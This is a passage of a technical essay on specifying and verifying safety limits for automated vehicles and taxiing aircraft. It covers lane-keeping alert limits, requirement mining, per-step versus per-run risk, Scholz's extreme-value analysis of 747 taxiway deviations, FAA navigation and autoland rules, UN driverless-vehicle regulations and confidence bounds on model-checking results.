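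### Knowing the position and holding it

A car can be in the wrong place for two reasons. Its position estimate may be wrong, or the estimate may be right and the steering may fail to keep the car where it should be. Kigotho and Rife (2021), in *Comparison of Rectangular and Elliptical Alert Limits for Lane-Keeping Applications*, separate the two. On a straight road, their condition is

position error < (lane width − vehicle width)/2 − tracking error,

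where the tracking error is the largest distance between the intended path and the path that the car follows according to its own estimate. They point out that Reid and colleagues set the tracking error to zero, and they do the same in their own calculations, calling it the most optimistic case.

The published limits on position error assume perfect steering. If a car can stray up to 0.25 m from its intended path, the limit falls from 0.57 m to 0.32 m on freeways and from 0.29 m to 0.04 m on local streets. The 0.04 m limit would be extremely hard to achieve. On local streets, localization and steering errors must together stay within 0.29 m, so an engineer who allows 0.29 m for localization and another 0.25 m for steering exceeds the limit.

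Simply adding the two errors covers the case where both are at their largest and in the same direction. This is too cautious for independent random errors, because their variances add. Reid and colleagues combine the uncertainties of the map and of the car's position on it this way, so standard deviations of 0.10 m each give 0.14 m rather than 0.20 m. But position and tracking errors are rarely independent, because the controller steers by the estimated position. In a long bend, for example, poor visibility and late steering can push the car to the same side. Simple addition is safer unless measurements justify another method.

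The margin can be divided the same way for aircraft. A 747 on a 75 ft taxiway has a total margin of 5.1 m, so if its controller keeps the estimated position within 1.5 m of the line, the estimate can be wrong by up to 3.6 m. Boeing's requirement applies the 1.5 m limit to the true position, so that limit has to cover both the control error and the estimation error. If TaxiNet's average position error of 1.185 m persisted in one direction, the controller would have about 0.3 m left.

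A navigation system cannot directly observe its position error during operation, so it continuously calculates an upper bound on that error, called the protection level. It raises an alarm when the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the largest tolerable position error. With a stricter alert limit, the system will therefore indicate that it is unusable more often.

### Too strict, and blind to time

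Kusari and Saha (2023), in *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles*, object to the limits of Reid and colleagues because the framework allows almost no departures from the lane and does not account for time or for differences between roads in what the surroundings permit.

The second objection is only partly fair, since Reid and colleagues do distinguish freeways from local streets, but by width and curvature rather than by what is on the other side of the line. Crossing the line by ten centimetres matters little beside an empty hard shoulder but means a crash if a concrete barrier is in the way. Kusari and Saha replace the hard limit with a smooth penalty for encroaching on the space beside the lane, which depends on factors including the type of boundary and the speed limit. This describes the danger better, but someone still has to set a maximum acceptable penalty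 to turn it into a requirement.

On the question of time, *Testing Between the Test Cases* contains a useful formula. If a car's steering angle is wrong by Δ (in radians) for T seconds, the car ends up about

v²T²Δ/(2L)

to one side, where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. The simulated car in that study travels at 8.94 m/s and has 0.668 m of room. A steering error of 0.84° uses this up in 1.85 seconds. Because T is squared, an error that lasts half as long may be four times as large. A limit on the size of an error, with no mention of its duration, therefore has to assume that the error lasts long enough to do harm, and it will be too strict for brief ones.

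Kigotho and Rife found that the geometry was also stricter than necessary. The rectangle that Reid and colleagues fit into the lane has to leave room for the largest sideways error and the largest error along the road at once. An ellipse of permitted errors excludes such combinations. If the two limits are equal, the ellipse helps little. On the 3 m lane with a 20 m radius, it raises the limit for the largest passenger vehicle from 0.33 m to 0.35 m. It helps much more with cameras and laser scanners, which locate a car more accurately across the road than along it because lane markings, kerbs and walls run along the road. With a sideways limit of 0.30 m, the ellipse raises the permitted error along the road from 0.68 m to 1.65 m. If the car may also be turned by 1.5°, no rectangle fits into the lane, while the ellipse still permits an error of 0.95 m along the road.

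Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, revised the limits for driver-assistance systems, in which a person supervises the car. They kept the rectangle because it is simple and cautious. The limits for lane keeping stayed at 0.72 m and 0.33 m before angular errors, since a supervising driver doesn't make the lane any wider. The revision adds separate limits for less demanding tasks:

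| What the car must know | Sideways limit, freeway (m) | Sideways limit, local street (m) |
|---|---|---|
| That it is entirely within its lane | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Which lane it is in | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| Which road it is on (two lanes) | 3.57 | 2.89 |

The value in the second row is roughly half the width of a lane, because a car can identify its lane as long as its estimated centre is in that lane. So a position error of 1 m is acceptable for a system that tells the driver which lane to take, but far too large for one that steers the car.

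### Limits learned from recordings

Engineers often have recordings of a system but no agreed limit. In 2011 Eugene Asarin, Alexandre Donzé, Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced parametric STL, in which letters replace some of the numbers in a formula. In G(|p| ≤ c), for example, c stands for an unknown distance. Requirement mining is the search for values of these letters that make the formula true of the recorded runs. Since c = 1,000 m would satisfy almost any recording, engineers look for the tightest value that works.

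For this formula, the answer is the largest distance from the line in any recording. More complicated formulas need a search, which can use bisection if the formula is monotone in c, meaning that raising c can never turn a pass into a failure. If the recordings fail at 0 m and pass at 10 m, bisection tests 5 m, keeps the half of the range in which the result changes, and repeats. Ten tests narrow the range to about 1 cm.

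With two letters, as in F≤τ G(|p| ≤ c), there is usually no single tightest answer. The invented run used earlier to explain robustness satisfies this formula for the following pairs, among others:

| Time allowed, τ (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest distance, c (m) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Allowing more time permits a tighter distance, and the recording alone is no basis for choosing between the pairs. The recording ends at 16 seconds, so the last two values depend on only one or two measurements and are misleadingly small.

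A limit mined from a handful of runs may fail on the next one. In 2013, Xiaoqing Jin, Donzé, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Sanjit Seshia therefore combined mining with a search for counterexamples. Their program finds the tightest values for the runs it has, then searches the simulator for a run that violates the resulting formula. If it finds one, it adds the run and mines again. It stops when the search finds no such run, which makes the limit plausible but does not prove it.

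The main objection to mining is that it fits a requirement to what a system does, not what it should do, so the system always passes. For the TaxiNet runs that failed at the runway intersection, the tightest limit they satisfy is more than 30 m, so a specification mined from them would permit the aircraft to leave the runway.

Mined limits are still useful if nobody mistakes them for safety requirements. Engineers can use them to check whether a new software version behaves worse than the old one. An unexpected value can also expose a fault, which is how Jin and colleagues found a bug in a prototype diesel-engine controller.

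One part of a limit can also come from data while the rest comes from physics. *Testing Between the Test Cases* fitted a time of 1.85 seconds to the steering errors at which simulated highway laps began to leave the lane, then used the same value on a second road. Because the fit depends on where the car actually crossed the line, it does not simply turn the system's usual behavior into a rule.

The SAVER toolbox also computes limits from data, but for a chosen probability. When the aircraft failed the 1 m requirement, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues calculated how much wider the limit would have to be for 90% of runs to meet it, using two methods:

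- The quantile method uses 381 runs and takes the distance that 90% of them do not exceed, which was 1.9 m.
- The scenario method needs 126 runs and takes the largest distance among them, which was 2.25 m.

The second figure is larger partly because it carries a stronger guarantee. With 381 runs, the measured share of runs within any given distance is accurate to 10 percentage points, at 99.9% confidence. The true probability of being within 1.9 m could therefore be as low as 80%. For the second figure, the scenario method guarantees at least 90% at the same confidence. The method is also more conservative than necessary, because 66 runs would be enough for a single unknown distance. If 10% of all runs exceed some distance, the chance that all 66 runs stay within it is 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1%.

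The choice of method can matter far more than this. In another example in the same paper, a network receives random inputs that are occasionally enormous. For a nominal probability of 99.9%, the quantile method reduces the permitted radius of the outputs from 20,000 to about 770, but the scenario method only to about 16,200.

Widening a limit until the system passes is a reasonable way to measure how much room it needs. The noisy aircraft needs about 2 m, which an engineer can compare with the room on the pavement. Putting the 2 m into the specification and then reporting that the system complies would be circular.

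### Verdicts that depend on the threshold

In the SAVER experiment, the verdict changes from fail to pass when the limit on distance from the line is around 2 m. With the same aircraft, network and noise, the verdict would have been a fail at Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, as at 1 m, and a pass at 8 m.

A verdict can also depend on millimetres. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, one steering network passed when its worst cross-track error and the limit were both reported as 2.19 ft. Allowing for rounding, the margin was at most about 2 mm. The limit is based on a car parallel to the lane, but a corner 2 m ahead of the car's centre moves outwards by 3.5 mm for every tenth of a degree the car points away from the lane. The car may well have touched the line even though the run counts as a pass.

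Some verdicts in the same study depend on the fitted time of 1.85 seconds. On the study's second road, an arterial, a network trained for bad visibility drove safely in fog and at night, but the verification program did not certify it. When fog or darkness varied along the road in the worst way found, the average steering error reached 1.18 times the permitted value in fog and 1.21 times at night. The paper notes that drivers take roughly 1.5 seconds to react to a surprise. Using that time instead would raise the permitted error by a factor of (1.85/1.5)² = 1.52, and both errors would fall within the limit. The highway verdicts stay the same even when the time varies by a factor of 1.7.

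Reporting results for several distances makes this dependence visible. The Markov chain of Păsăreanu and colleagues has class boundaries at 1.6, 4.8 and 8 m, and its published error rates give the probability of passing each of them within three control steps, from a perfect start:

| Distance from the line (m) | Probability of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 77% |
| 4.8 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.9% |

A requirement that the probability be at most 5% fails at 4.8 m and is met at 8 m. The pavement limit for a 747, 5.1 m, lies between the two. If the chain described a 747, the probability of a wheel leaving the taxiway would be between 0.9% and 11%, and the 8 m result alone would not show that it could be as high as 11%.

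A curve also helps in comparing systems, because the better system at one distance may be the worse one at another. The following invented figures show how many of 1,000 runs exceeded each distance:

| Distance (m) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 15 |
| System B | 700 | 300 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

System A usually follows the line closely but sometimes loses it altogether, while System B wanders but never goes far. With a limit of 1.5 m, A looks much better, with 3% violations to B's 8%. With a limit of 5 m, A has 20 violations and B has none. An engineer who saw only the first comparison would choose A, the system that runs off the pavement. Two of the retrained versions of TaxiNet are a real example. They were nearly equal at 1.5 m but left the runway at very different rates.

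A curve needs more data than a single point if one wants to rely on all of it. The quantile method in SAVER uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the measured and the true curve at every distance at once. Its advantage is that the tester may pick a distance after seeing the results without weakening the guarantee. The number of runs needed is

N ≥ ln(2/β)/(2ε²),

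where ε is the largest permitted gap and 1 − β is the confidence. For 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, ε is 4.3 percentage points. System B's zero violations at 8 m then show only that the true probability is below 4.3%. If the tester had fixed 8 m in advance and looked at nothing else, the same zero would show, at the same confidence, that the probability is below 0.3%. Reducing ε to 0.1 percentage points for the whole curve at 99.9% confidence takes 3.8 million runs.

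It is therefore better to calculate the safety limit from the pavement and the wheels before testing begins, and to judge the system at that distance. The rest of the curve can still show how well the aircraft tracks the line, and an uncertainty of a few percentage points matters much less for that purpose.

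## How small a probability, and per what

A 747 on a 75 ft taxiway has 5.1 m of room on either side, but no engineer can guarantee that an automatic system will stay within that margin on every run. The specification must therefore bound the probability of a violation and define the unit of exposure, such as one taxi run. A bound of 0.001 per taxi run is not very strict, since an airport with 1,000 runs a day would see about one violation a day at that rate.

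### From steps to runs and hours

Let h be the probability of a violation in one step, given that none has happened before. If h is the same for every step, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

Conversely, a limit of q over n steps allows 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n) per step. Suppose that a taxi run lasts ten minutes and the controller acts once a second. A run then has 600 steps, and an hour of taxiing has six runs. A limit of 0.001 allows very different risks depending on its unit:

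| Unit of the 0.001 limit | Risk per step | Risk per run | Risk per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Run | 0.0000017 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Hour | 0.00000028 | 0.00017 | 0.001 |

As long as n × h is small, the result is almost exactly n × h, so one can simply multiply.

The formula fails if the risk changes during the run. In the Markov chain that Păsăreanu and colleagues built for TaxiNet, the probability of violating either limit within three steps is 2.6%. Extending this to 100 steps with the formula gives 59%, but the chain gives 89.6%. The first three steps are safer than the later ones because the run starts perfectly, and the risk later settles at about 2.3% per step.

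Testers often know only the average share of steps in which the aircraft is beyond the limit. Using that share as h assumes that the bad steps are independent of each other. If the share is one in 1,000 and the bad steps are scattered at random, 45% of runs contain at least one. That figure drops to at most 2% if all the bad steps fall in the 2% of runs that head into a low sun. Without assuming independence, the risk per run can be anywhere between the average share per step and n times that share, here 0.1% to 60%.

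When failures share a cause, the formula therefore tends to overstate the risk per run. But with backups, harm occurs only if everything fails at once, so a shared cause makes the true risk higher than the product of the separate probabilities, as with TaxiNet's ten rejected images in a row.

Converting between some units requires knowing how people use the vehicle. A risk of 10⁻⁶ per landing is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour on one-hour flights and 10⁻⁷ on ten-hour flights. An airline could therefore improve its hourly figure by flying longer routes without making any landing safer. Per-kilometre figures for cars have the same weakness, because a kilometre of motorway contains fewer junctions than a kilometre of city street.

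### How far piloted 747s stray

One way to choose a probability is to measure what human pilots achieve. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began doing this in 1999 to find out whether the Airbus A380 and other very large aircraft could use existing 75 ft taxiways. Airports might otherwise have faced long and expensive rebuilding, as DiPilato and Vitagliano explain in *Overview of the Taxiway Centerline Deviation Study at Airplane Design Group III* (2015). The A380 was not yet flying, so the researchers measured the Boeing 747.

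Scholz (2003) analysed the data from John F. Kennedy airport (JFK) in New York for Boeing and the FAA in *Statistical Extreme Value Analysis of JFK Taxiway Centerline Deviations for 747 Aircraft*. Lasers beside two straight taxiways measured the distance to the tyres of passing aircraft, to within 1 or 2 inches. Cleaning the data left 2,518 passages. For each, Scholz used the distance between the centreline and the midpoint of the main wheels as they crossed one laser beam. He subtracted small systematic offsets, which he attributed partly to the pilot sitting to one side of the aircraft's axis. He later added 0.75 ft to the calculated limits to allow for these offsets.

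The largest corrected deviation was 8.63 ft, about half the 16.8 ft at which an outer tyre reaches the edge of the pavement. Counting the deviations that reached the edge would give a risk of zero, and 2,518 passages are far too few to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred thousand from one in ten million. Scholz therefore used extreme-value theory, which shows that, under broad conditions, the far ends of very different distributions take one of a small family of shapes. The analyst estimates the shape from the largest deviations. With the right shape, these deviations lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against suitably rescaled probabilities, and the analyst extends that line beyond the data. For JFK, Scholz used the 200 largest deviations, according to a National Academies Press study of airport spacing.

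The extended line reaches a two-sided risk (deviations to the left and right combined) of 2·10⁻⁷ at 15.49 ft (4.72 m). The estimated probability that a tyre goes past the edge of a 75 ft taxiway is 3.17·10⁻⁸ per passage, or about one in 32 million, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.94·10⁻⁷.

### Bad readings and a second airport

Scholz had to discard the first version of the JFK data. A laser normally took five readings of each wheel and reported their average, but some of these readings differed by more than 34 ft, and he could not find out how the records had been filtered. He went back to the raw readings, which contained up to 19,672 possible pairs from the two lasers, many of them from aircraft other than 747s. He dropped cases where the readings of one wheel differed by more than 1 ft or the wheel spacing did not fit a 747.

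Implausibly large deviations could not simply be discarded, because large deviations are what the study is about, as Scholz (2003) points out in *Statistical Extreme Value Analysis of ANC Taxiway Centerline Deviations for 747 Aircraft*, a companion study of Anchorage airport in Alaska. One of the JFK filters may still have removed some real ones. It rejected any passage in which the sideways spacing between nose and main wheels, measured as each crossed the beam, differed from the expected value by more than 1.5 ft. In a turn, the main wheels cut inside the path of the nose wheel, by more than 1.5 ft for a 747 in a steady turn with a radius below about 600 m. The filter could therefore have rejected passages in which the pilot was steering firmly back towards the line.

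One of the lasers also failed in January 2000. Dan Cohen-Nir and Richard Marchi later found that the JFK equipment had recorded several deviations that would have put a 747 off the taxiway, within a short time and while only one laser was working. The National Academies Press study therefore used only the Anchorage results. This objection is weaker for Scholz's final sample, which contains only passages that both lasers recorded.

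At Anchorage, Scholz had 9,796 passages, mainly by freighters and possibly including a few aircraft of other types. The JFK deviations were spread about 1.1 times as widely but otherwise had much the same distribution. He divided them by 1.1, pooled the two sets and scaled the results back up for JFK. The table gives the distance from the centreline that corresponds to each risk:

| Two-sided risk | JFK data alone (ft) | Anchorage data alone (ft) | JFK, from pooled data (ft) |
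|---|---|---|---|
| 2·10⁻³ | 7.62 | 6.74 | 7.38 |
| 2·10⁻⁴ | 9.78 | 8.88 | 9.73 |
| 2·10⁻⁵ | 11.80 | 11.23 | 12.26 |
| 2·10⁻⁶ | 13.70 | 13.79 | 14.97 |
| 2·10⁻⁷ | 15.49 | 16.59 | 17.89 |

The two results for JFK differ by only 0.24 ft in the top row, where there are observations, but by 2.4 ft in the bottom row, because the curves bend in opposite directions. Each tenfold reduction in risk adds less distance than the one before when only the JFK data are used (from 2.16 ft down to 1.79 ft), but more when the data are pooled (from 2.35 ft up to 2.92 ft).

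This small difference in shape has a large effect on the estimated risk at the pavement edge:

| Taxiway width (ft) | JFK data alone | Its 95% upper bound | JFK, from pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.17·10⁻⁸ | 1.94·10⁻⁷ | 4.51·10⁻⁷ |
| 82 | 1.62·10⁻¹⁰ | 2.13·10⁻⁹ | 3.25·10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 1.17·10⁻¹⁸ | 5.73·10⁻¹⁶ | 8.66·10⁻¹¹ |

For a 75 ft taxiway, pooling raises the estimate by a factor of 14, to more than twice the earlier upper bound. Scholz had warned that the bounds left out uncertainty from the number of extreme values used and from the estimated shape of the curve. For a 100 ft taxiway, pooling raises the estimate by a factor of about 74 million. A figure such as 10⁻¹⁸ depends far more on the choice of curve than on how aircraft behave.

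Even a well-chosen curve assumes that the largest deviations have the same causes as the moderate ones. Scholz notes that pilots who see the edge approaching may correct more strongly, which would make the true risk lower than the estimate. A rare cause, such as a steering failure, may also never have occurred during the measurements, which would make the true risk higher.

### One point or the whole taxiway

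All these figures are for passing one fixed point. If "at x" labels the moment when the main wheels pass that point, and p is the cross-track error in feet, the corresponding PCTL query is

P=? [F (at x ∧ |p| > 16.8)].

Dropping "at x" gives the probability that a tyre passes the edge anywhere along the taxiway, which Scholz calls the lengthwise risk. It cannot be lower than the risk at any one point. He considered it more relevant but could not estimate it because each taxiway had lasers at only two places.

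If every aircraft kept a constant distance from the line, the risk along the whole taxiway would equal the risk at one point. If a 3 km taxiway behaved like 30 independent points, each with the original JFK risk, the lengthwise risk would be 1 − (1 − 3.17·10⁻⁸)³⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. Real aircraft weave somewhat, and Scholz suspected that the raised lights beside the centreline at Anchorage made this worse, because pilots steer to avoid bumping over them. Deviations at the two lasers, which were 150 ft apart, were highly correlated, but the data are not enough to determine how far that correlation extends.

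The right exposure depends on the hazard. For a collision with a fixed sign, it is the risk at one point, calculated for the wingtip. For leaving the pavement, it is the risk along the taxiway's length. The choice affects any comparison with a target. The National Academies Press study accepts a wingtip collision risk of up to 10⁻⁷ per operation because the worst credible outcome is damage to the aircraft. If that limit were applied to tyres leaving a 75 ft taxiway, the JFK estimate would meet it before pooling and exceed it afterwards, although neither figure covers a whole operation.

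### 95% of the time

Aviation already has requirements that combine a sideways distance with a probability. Required navigation performance (RNP) is a family of standards for how closely an aircraft must follow its route. The number in a name such as RNP 0.3 is a distance in nautical miles (0.3 NM is 556 m). The FAA's *Approval Guidance for RNP Operations and Barometric Vertical Navigation* (2016) applies 0.3 NM to the final approach and 1 NM to the stages before it.

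Let e be the total sideways error in nautical miles, which combines the errors in steering, in the position estimate and in the definition of the path. Let share(A) be the fraction of the flight time during which A is true. The main sideways rules for the final approach are then:

- Accuracy: the error must be within 0.3 NM for at least 95% of the total flight time, or share(|e| ≤ 0.3) ≥ 0.95.
- Malfunctions: equipment faults may push the error beyond twice that distance with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per hour, or P≤10⁻⁵ [F≤1h (fault ∧ |e| > 0.6)], where "fault" means that a malfunction caused the error.
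- Monitoring: the system, or the system and pilot together, must raise an alert if the accuracy requirement is not met or if the probability of exceeding 0.6 NM is greater than 10⁻⁵. The second condition is G(Pr(|e| > 0.6) > 10⁻⁵ → alert), where the arrow means "if … then" and Pr is a probability estimated during the flight.

A separate alerting rule covers errors in satellite signals, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The FAA also recommends keeping the steering error within 0.25 NM 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this leaves √(0.3² − 0.25²) = 0.17 NM for the position estimate.

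The monitoring rule doesn't specify whether its 10⁻⁵ is per hour, per approach or something else. SKYbrary's *Required Navigation Performance (RNP)* (2025), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, also gives the number without a unit. The formula above treats it as the probability at the present moment. If it were per hour or per approach, the system would have to raise the alert under different conditions.

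For a normally distributed error, the limit at twice the distance is stricter than the 95% limit. An error that is within 0.3 NM exactly 95% of the time exceeds 0.6 NM with a probability of about 9·10⁻⁵, nine times the alerting level. To reduce that probability to 10⁻⁵, the aircraft would have to be within 0.3 NM about 97.3% of the time.

The accuracy rule concerns 95% of the time, which is different from 95% of flights. The requirement for flights would be P≥0.95 [G(|e| ≤ 0.3)]. In the following invented examples, an airline makes 100 flights of 100 minutes each:

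| Time beyond the limit | Share of total time within it | Flights within it throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes on every flight | 95% | 0% |
| The whole of five flights | 95% | 95% |
| 1 minute on half of the flights | 99.5% | 50% |

If all flights are the same length and 95% of them stay within the limit throughout, then the system is within the limit for at least 95% of the total flight time. The reverse does not hold, as the first and last rows show.

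Compliance with the requirement in the second row also depends on whether flight time is counted across all flights or for each one. The FAA's *Section 2. Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)*, part of its manual for pilots, refers to 95% of the flight time "by the population of aircraft". By that measure the airline complies, even though one flight in 20 is off course throughout. An older international *Manual on Required Navigation Performance (RNP)* instead requires 95% of the flight time "on any portion of any single flight", which the off-course flights violate.

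Taken literally, the older wording is far stricter than anyone can have intended. If an aircraft is beyond the limit for two seconds, those two seconds are a portion of the flight, and the aircraft is within the limit for 0% of that portion. The rule would then be equivalent to "always within the limit", and the 95% would have no effect. A formal version would have to specify the portions in advance, for example as the stages of an approach.

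### Limits per landing

For automatic landing in very poor visibility, the FAA counts risk per landing. Its *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (AC 20-191) gives guidance on how manufacturers can show that their systems are acceptable, but it is not itself law. Its limits assume a runway 150 ft wide. In the formulas below, d is the distance in feet from the centreline to the outermost tyre, and i is the receiver's indicated deviation from the landing beam, in microamps.

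| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Touch down within 70 ft of the centreline, without faults | P≤10⁻⁶ [F (touchdown ∧ d > 70)] |
| The same, with an undetected fault in satellite-based guidance | P≤10⁻⁵ [F (touchdown ∧ d > 70)] |
| Stay within 70 ft from touchdown until reaching a safe taxi speed | P≤10⁻⁶ [F (rollout ∧ d > 70)] |
| Stay on the runway despite malfunctions of low-speed steering | P≤10⁻⁷ [F (rollout ∧ d > 75)] |
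| Land successfully after descending below 500 ft | P≥0.95 [F landed] |
| Follow the beam closely from 300 ft to touchdown | share(\|i\| ≤ 25) ≥ 0.95 |

The 95% in the last two rows is a share of approaches in one and a share of time in the other. Up to one approach in 20 may end with the aircraft climbing away to try again. The tracking rule permits a short deviation on every approach. At a descent rate of 12 ft per second, the last 300 ft take 25 seconds, so the aircraft may deviate for 5% of that time, or 1.25 seconds.

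The touchdown limit applies at one moment, like Scholz's risk at a point, while the rollout limit applies along the whole path. Since rollout begins at touchdown, a system that meets the rollout requirement also meets the fault-free touchdown requirement.

The limits for faults apply to different sets of landings. The 10⁻⁵ limit covers only landings in which the guidance fault is already present, so manufacturers may not reduce the result by arguing that such faults are rare. The 10⁻⁷ limit covers all landings, so it includes the chance that the steering malfunctions. For takeoff guidance, the FAA similarly forbids manufacturers to factor in how few takeoffs happen in low visibility. If one takeoff in 100 is in fog and the system fails in one of every 10,000 of those, the average over all takeoffs is one failure in a million, but passengers taking off in fog face a risk of one in 10,000.

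Calculating the probability of an equipment failure also requires an exposure time. For a system that disconnects safely after a fault, the FAA uses the average time from a height of 100 ft to touchdown. For a system that can continue after a single fault, it uses the time from 200 ft. At a descent rate of 12 ft per second, these times are about 8 and 17 seconds. For a component that fails once in 10,000 hours, the probabilities of failure during those periods are about 2·10⁻⁷ and 5·10⁻⁷. Faults that already exist at the start of the period must be counted separately, because multiplying the failure rate by a few seconds would miss them.

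One could adapt the rollout requirement to automatic taxiing. It keeps tyres 5 ft inside the runway edge, so on a 75 ft taxiway the limit would be 32.5 ft:

P≤10⁻⁶ [F (taxiing ∧ d > 32.5)].

For a 747, whose outer tyres are 20.7 ft from its midpoint, this allows the midpoint to be up to 11.8 ft from the line. The JFK data give human pilots a risk of 2·10⁻⁵ of exceeding that distance at a single point, so piloted 747s would fail the borrowed requirement by a factor of at least 20. A reserve of 5 ft takes up little of a 150 ft runway but nearly a third of the room a 747 has on a 75 ft taxiway, so the distance and the probability have to be chosen together.

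### A safety case instead of a number

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. They must validate their vehicles in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report their performance after sale. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data.

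The central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that in March 2026 one of the drafting group's leaders explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, prepared a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and, as UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes, a parallel global technical regulation with the same main elements.

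The best argument for numerical targets is that evidence can refute a claim to meet them. If the true risk is 10⁻⁶ per landing, the chance of a violation in 1,000 test landings is 0.1%, so a single violation is strong evidence that the system misses the target. Showing that a system meets the target takes far more data. After the same violation, a manufacturer with a plausible explanation could still claim "no unreasonable risk".

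Numbers also help with decisions about cost. Assuming that pilots steer an A380 as they steer a 747, Scholz estimated from the JFK data that the A380's wider landing gear would raise the risk at the edge of a 75 ft taxiway from 3.17·10⁻⁸ to 1.41·10⁻⁶. Officials could weigh this 44-fold increase against the cost of widening taxiways. In 2003, the FAA concluded that the A380 could use straight 75 ft taxiways, according to DiPilato and Vitagliano.

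Supporters of the UN approach can reply that roads lack the conditions that make aviation's numbers workable. A landing is a single manoeuvre on a runway of known width, guided by signals that must meet international standards, and the FAA even supplies wind models for the simulations. A car meets far more kinds of situation, and a limit on lane departures covers only some of the ways it can do harm. The same gap exists on taxiways. In almost every taxiway collision that the National Academies Press study examined, another aircraft or a movable object was in the path of the wing, and straying from the centreline was not the cause. A safety case can cover both straying and obstacles, whereas an aircraft could meet an extremely strict limit on cross-track error and still hit a parked truck.

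Very small probabilities can also create false confidence. The JFK estimate rose 14-fold when more data became available, even though the original study was careful and covered one aircraft type on straight pavement. An estimate for a car in city traffic would depend on many more assumptions.

But leaving the number out of the regulation does not remove the need for one. To show that a system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, someone has to compare two rates:

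P(harm | system) ≤ P(harm | competent driver).

The system's failure rate and the human rate it is compared with need the same measure of exposure, the same roads and the same definition of harm. If the regulator does not fix these, a manufacturer could compare its own record on quiet motorways with an average for all roads, or with one that includes drunk drivers. The human rate may be as hard to estimate as the system's, as the 747 studies show. Monitoring after sale also needs a measure of exposure, because a count of ten lane departures means little without the number of hours or kilometres driven.

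The two approaches also overlap. The FAA requests an analysis of hazards and combinations of faults in addition to its limit of 10⁻⁶, and the UN rules allow numerical limits. According to UNECE, China's representative described national rules that build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. A manufacturer can also include a bound such as P≤q [F≤1h (automated ∧ outside lane)] in its safety case, as one claim among many. If it commits to q before the vehicles go on sale, the monitoring reports can later show that the bound was wrong.

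## When the stated probability holds

A safety case might state a 0.9% probability that an aircraft leaves the taxiway within three control steps. One aircraft leaving the taxiway does not contradict that figure, because 0.9% is not zero. The figure may be wrong, and the true probability could be 1.2%, because engineers estimate a network's error rates from a limited number of images. Or it may be correct for the images but irrelevant, because they show a taxiway by day and the aircraft is taxiing at dusk.

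A better network or controller reduces the chance of a violation, and more images reduce the uncertainty about the error rates. But only evidence from dusk can show whether the model applies at dusk.

### Confidence intervals for a model checker's result

TaxiNet mistook a right heading for a left one in 211 of 1,972 images, or 10.7%. A standard 95% confidence interval for this error rate runs from 9.3% to 12.1%. The 95% means that if many teams each collected 1,972 images under the same conditions and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The hand calculation gave a 0.98% probability of a heading violation within two steps. If every other entry in the TaxiNet tables were exact, the interval for the error rate would give a range of about 0.85% to 1.10% for that probability.

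The other entries are estimates too. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used FACT, a model checker that takes four inputs:

- the Markov chain, with a letter in place of each estimated probability
- a PCTL formula
- a permitted error level δ, such as 0.05
- the number of times each transition occurred in the data, taken straight from the confusion matrix.

The output is an interval that contains the true probability of the formula with a confidence of 1 − δ. FACT first derives an algebraic expression for that probability, with letters instead of numbers. It then uses the counts to calculate a range for each letter, wide enough for all the ranges to hold at once. Finally, it searches for the smallest and largest values of the expression within those ranges.

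Both stages slow down as the expression grows. With a two-hour limit, Păsăreanu and colleagues could not get beyond N = 4 (three control steps), whereas PRISM, which works with fixed probabilities, easily handles N = 30.

Even for N = 4, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out the transitions for errors such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. The network never made that error in 2,101 images, so its estimated probability is zero, but the true probability may be higher. Strictly, such an error needs its own letter and a count of zero. The researchers could check the effect of the omission only on the heading query for the unguarded system, and only up to N = 3. In that check, including the transitions increased the calculation time from 6 seconds to 141 and barely changed the interval.

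FACT also had trouble with very small probabilities, and aviation limits are often that small. Its intervals for the probability that the guarded system aborts did not consistently widen as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small values.

### What 11,000 images can show

A simple calculation shows how much a count of zero is worth. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

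p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability per trial, p, is about 3/n. If p were larger, at least one failure would have occurred with a probability of more than 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

Boeing's 11,108 images therefore cannot by themselves support a failure bound below 3/11,108, or 2.7·10⁻⁴ per image, even if a network classifies all of them correctly. A bound of one in a million would require three million images without a failure. TaxiNet made thousands of errors on these images, so the rule applies only to kinds of error it never made.

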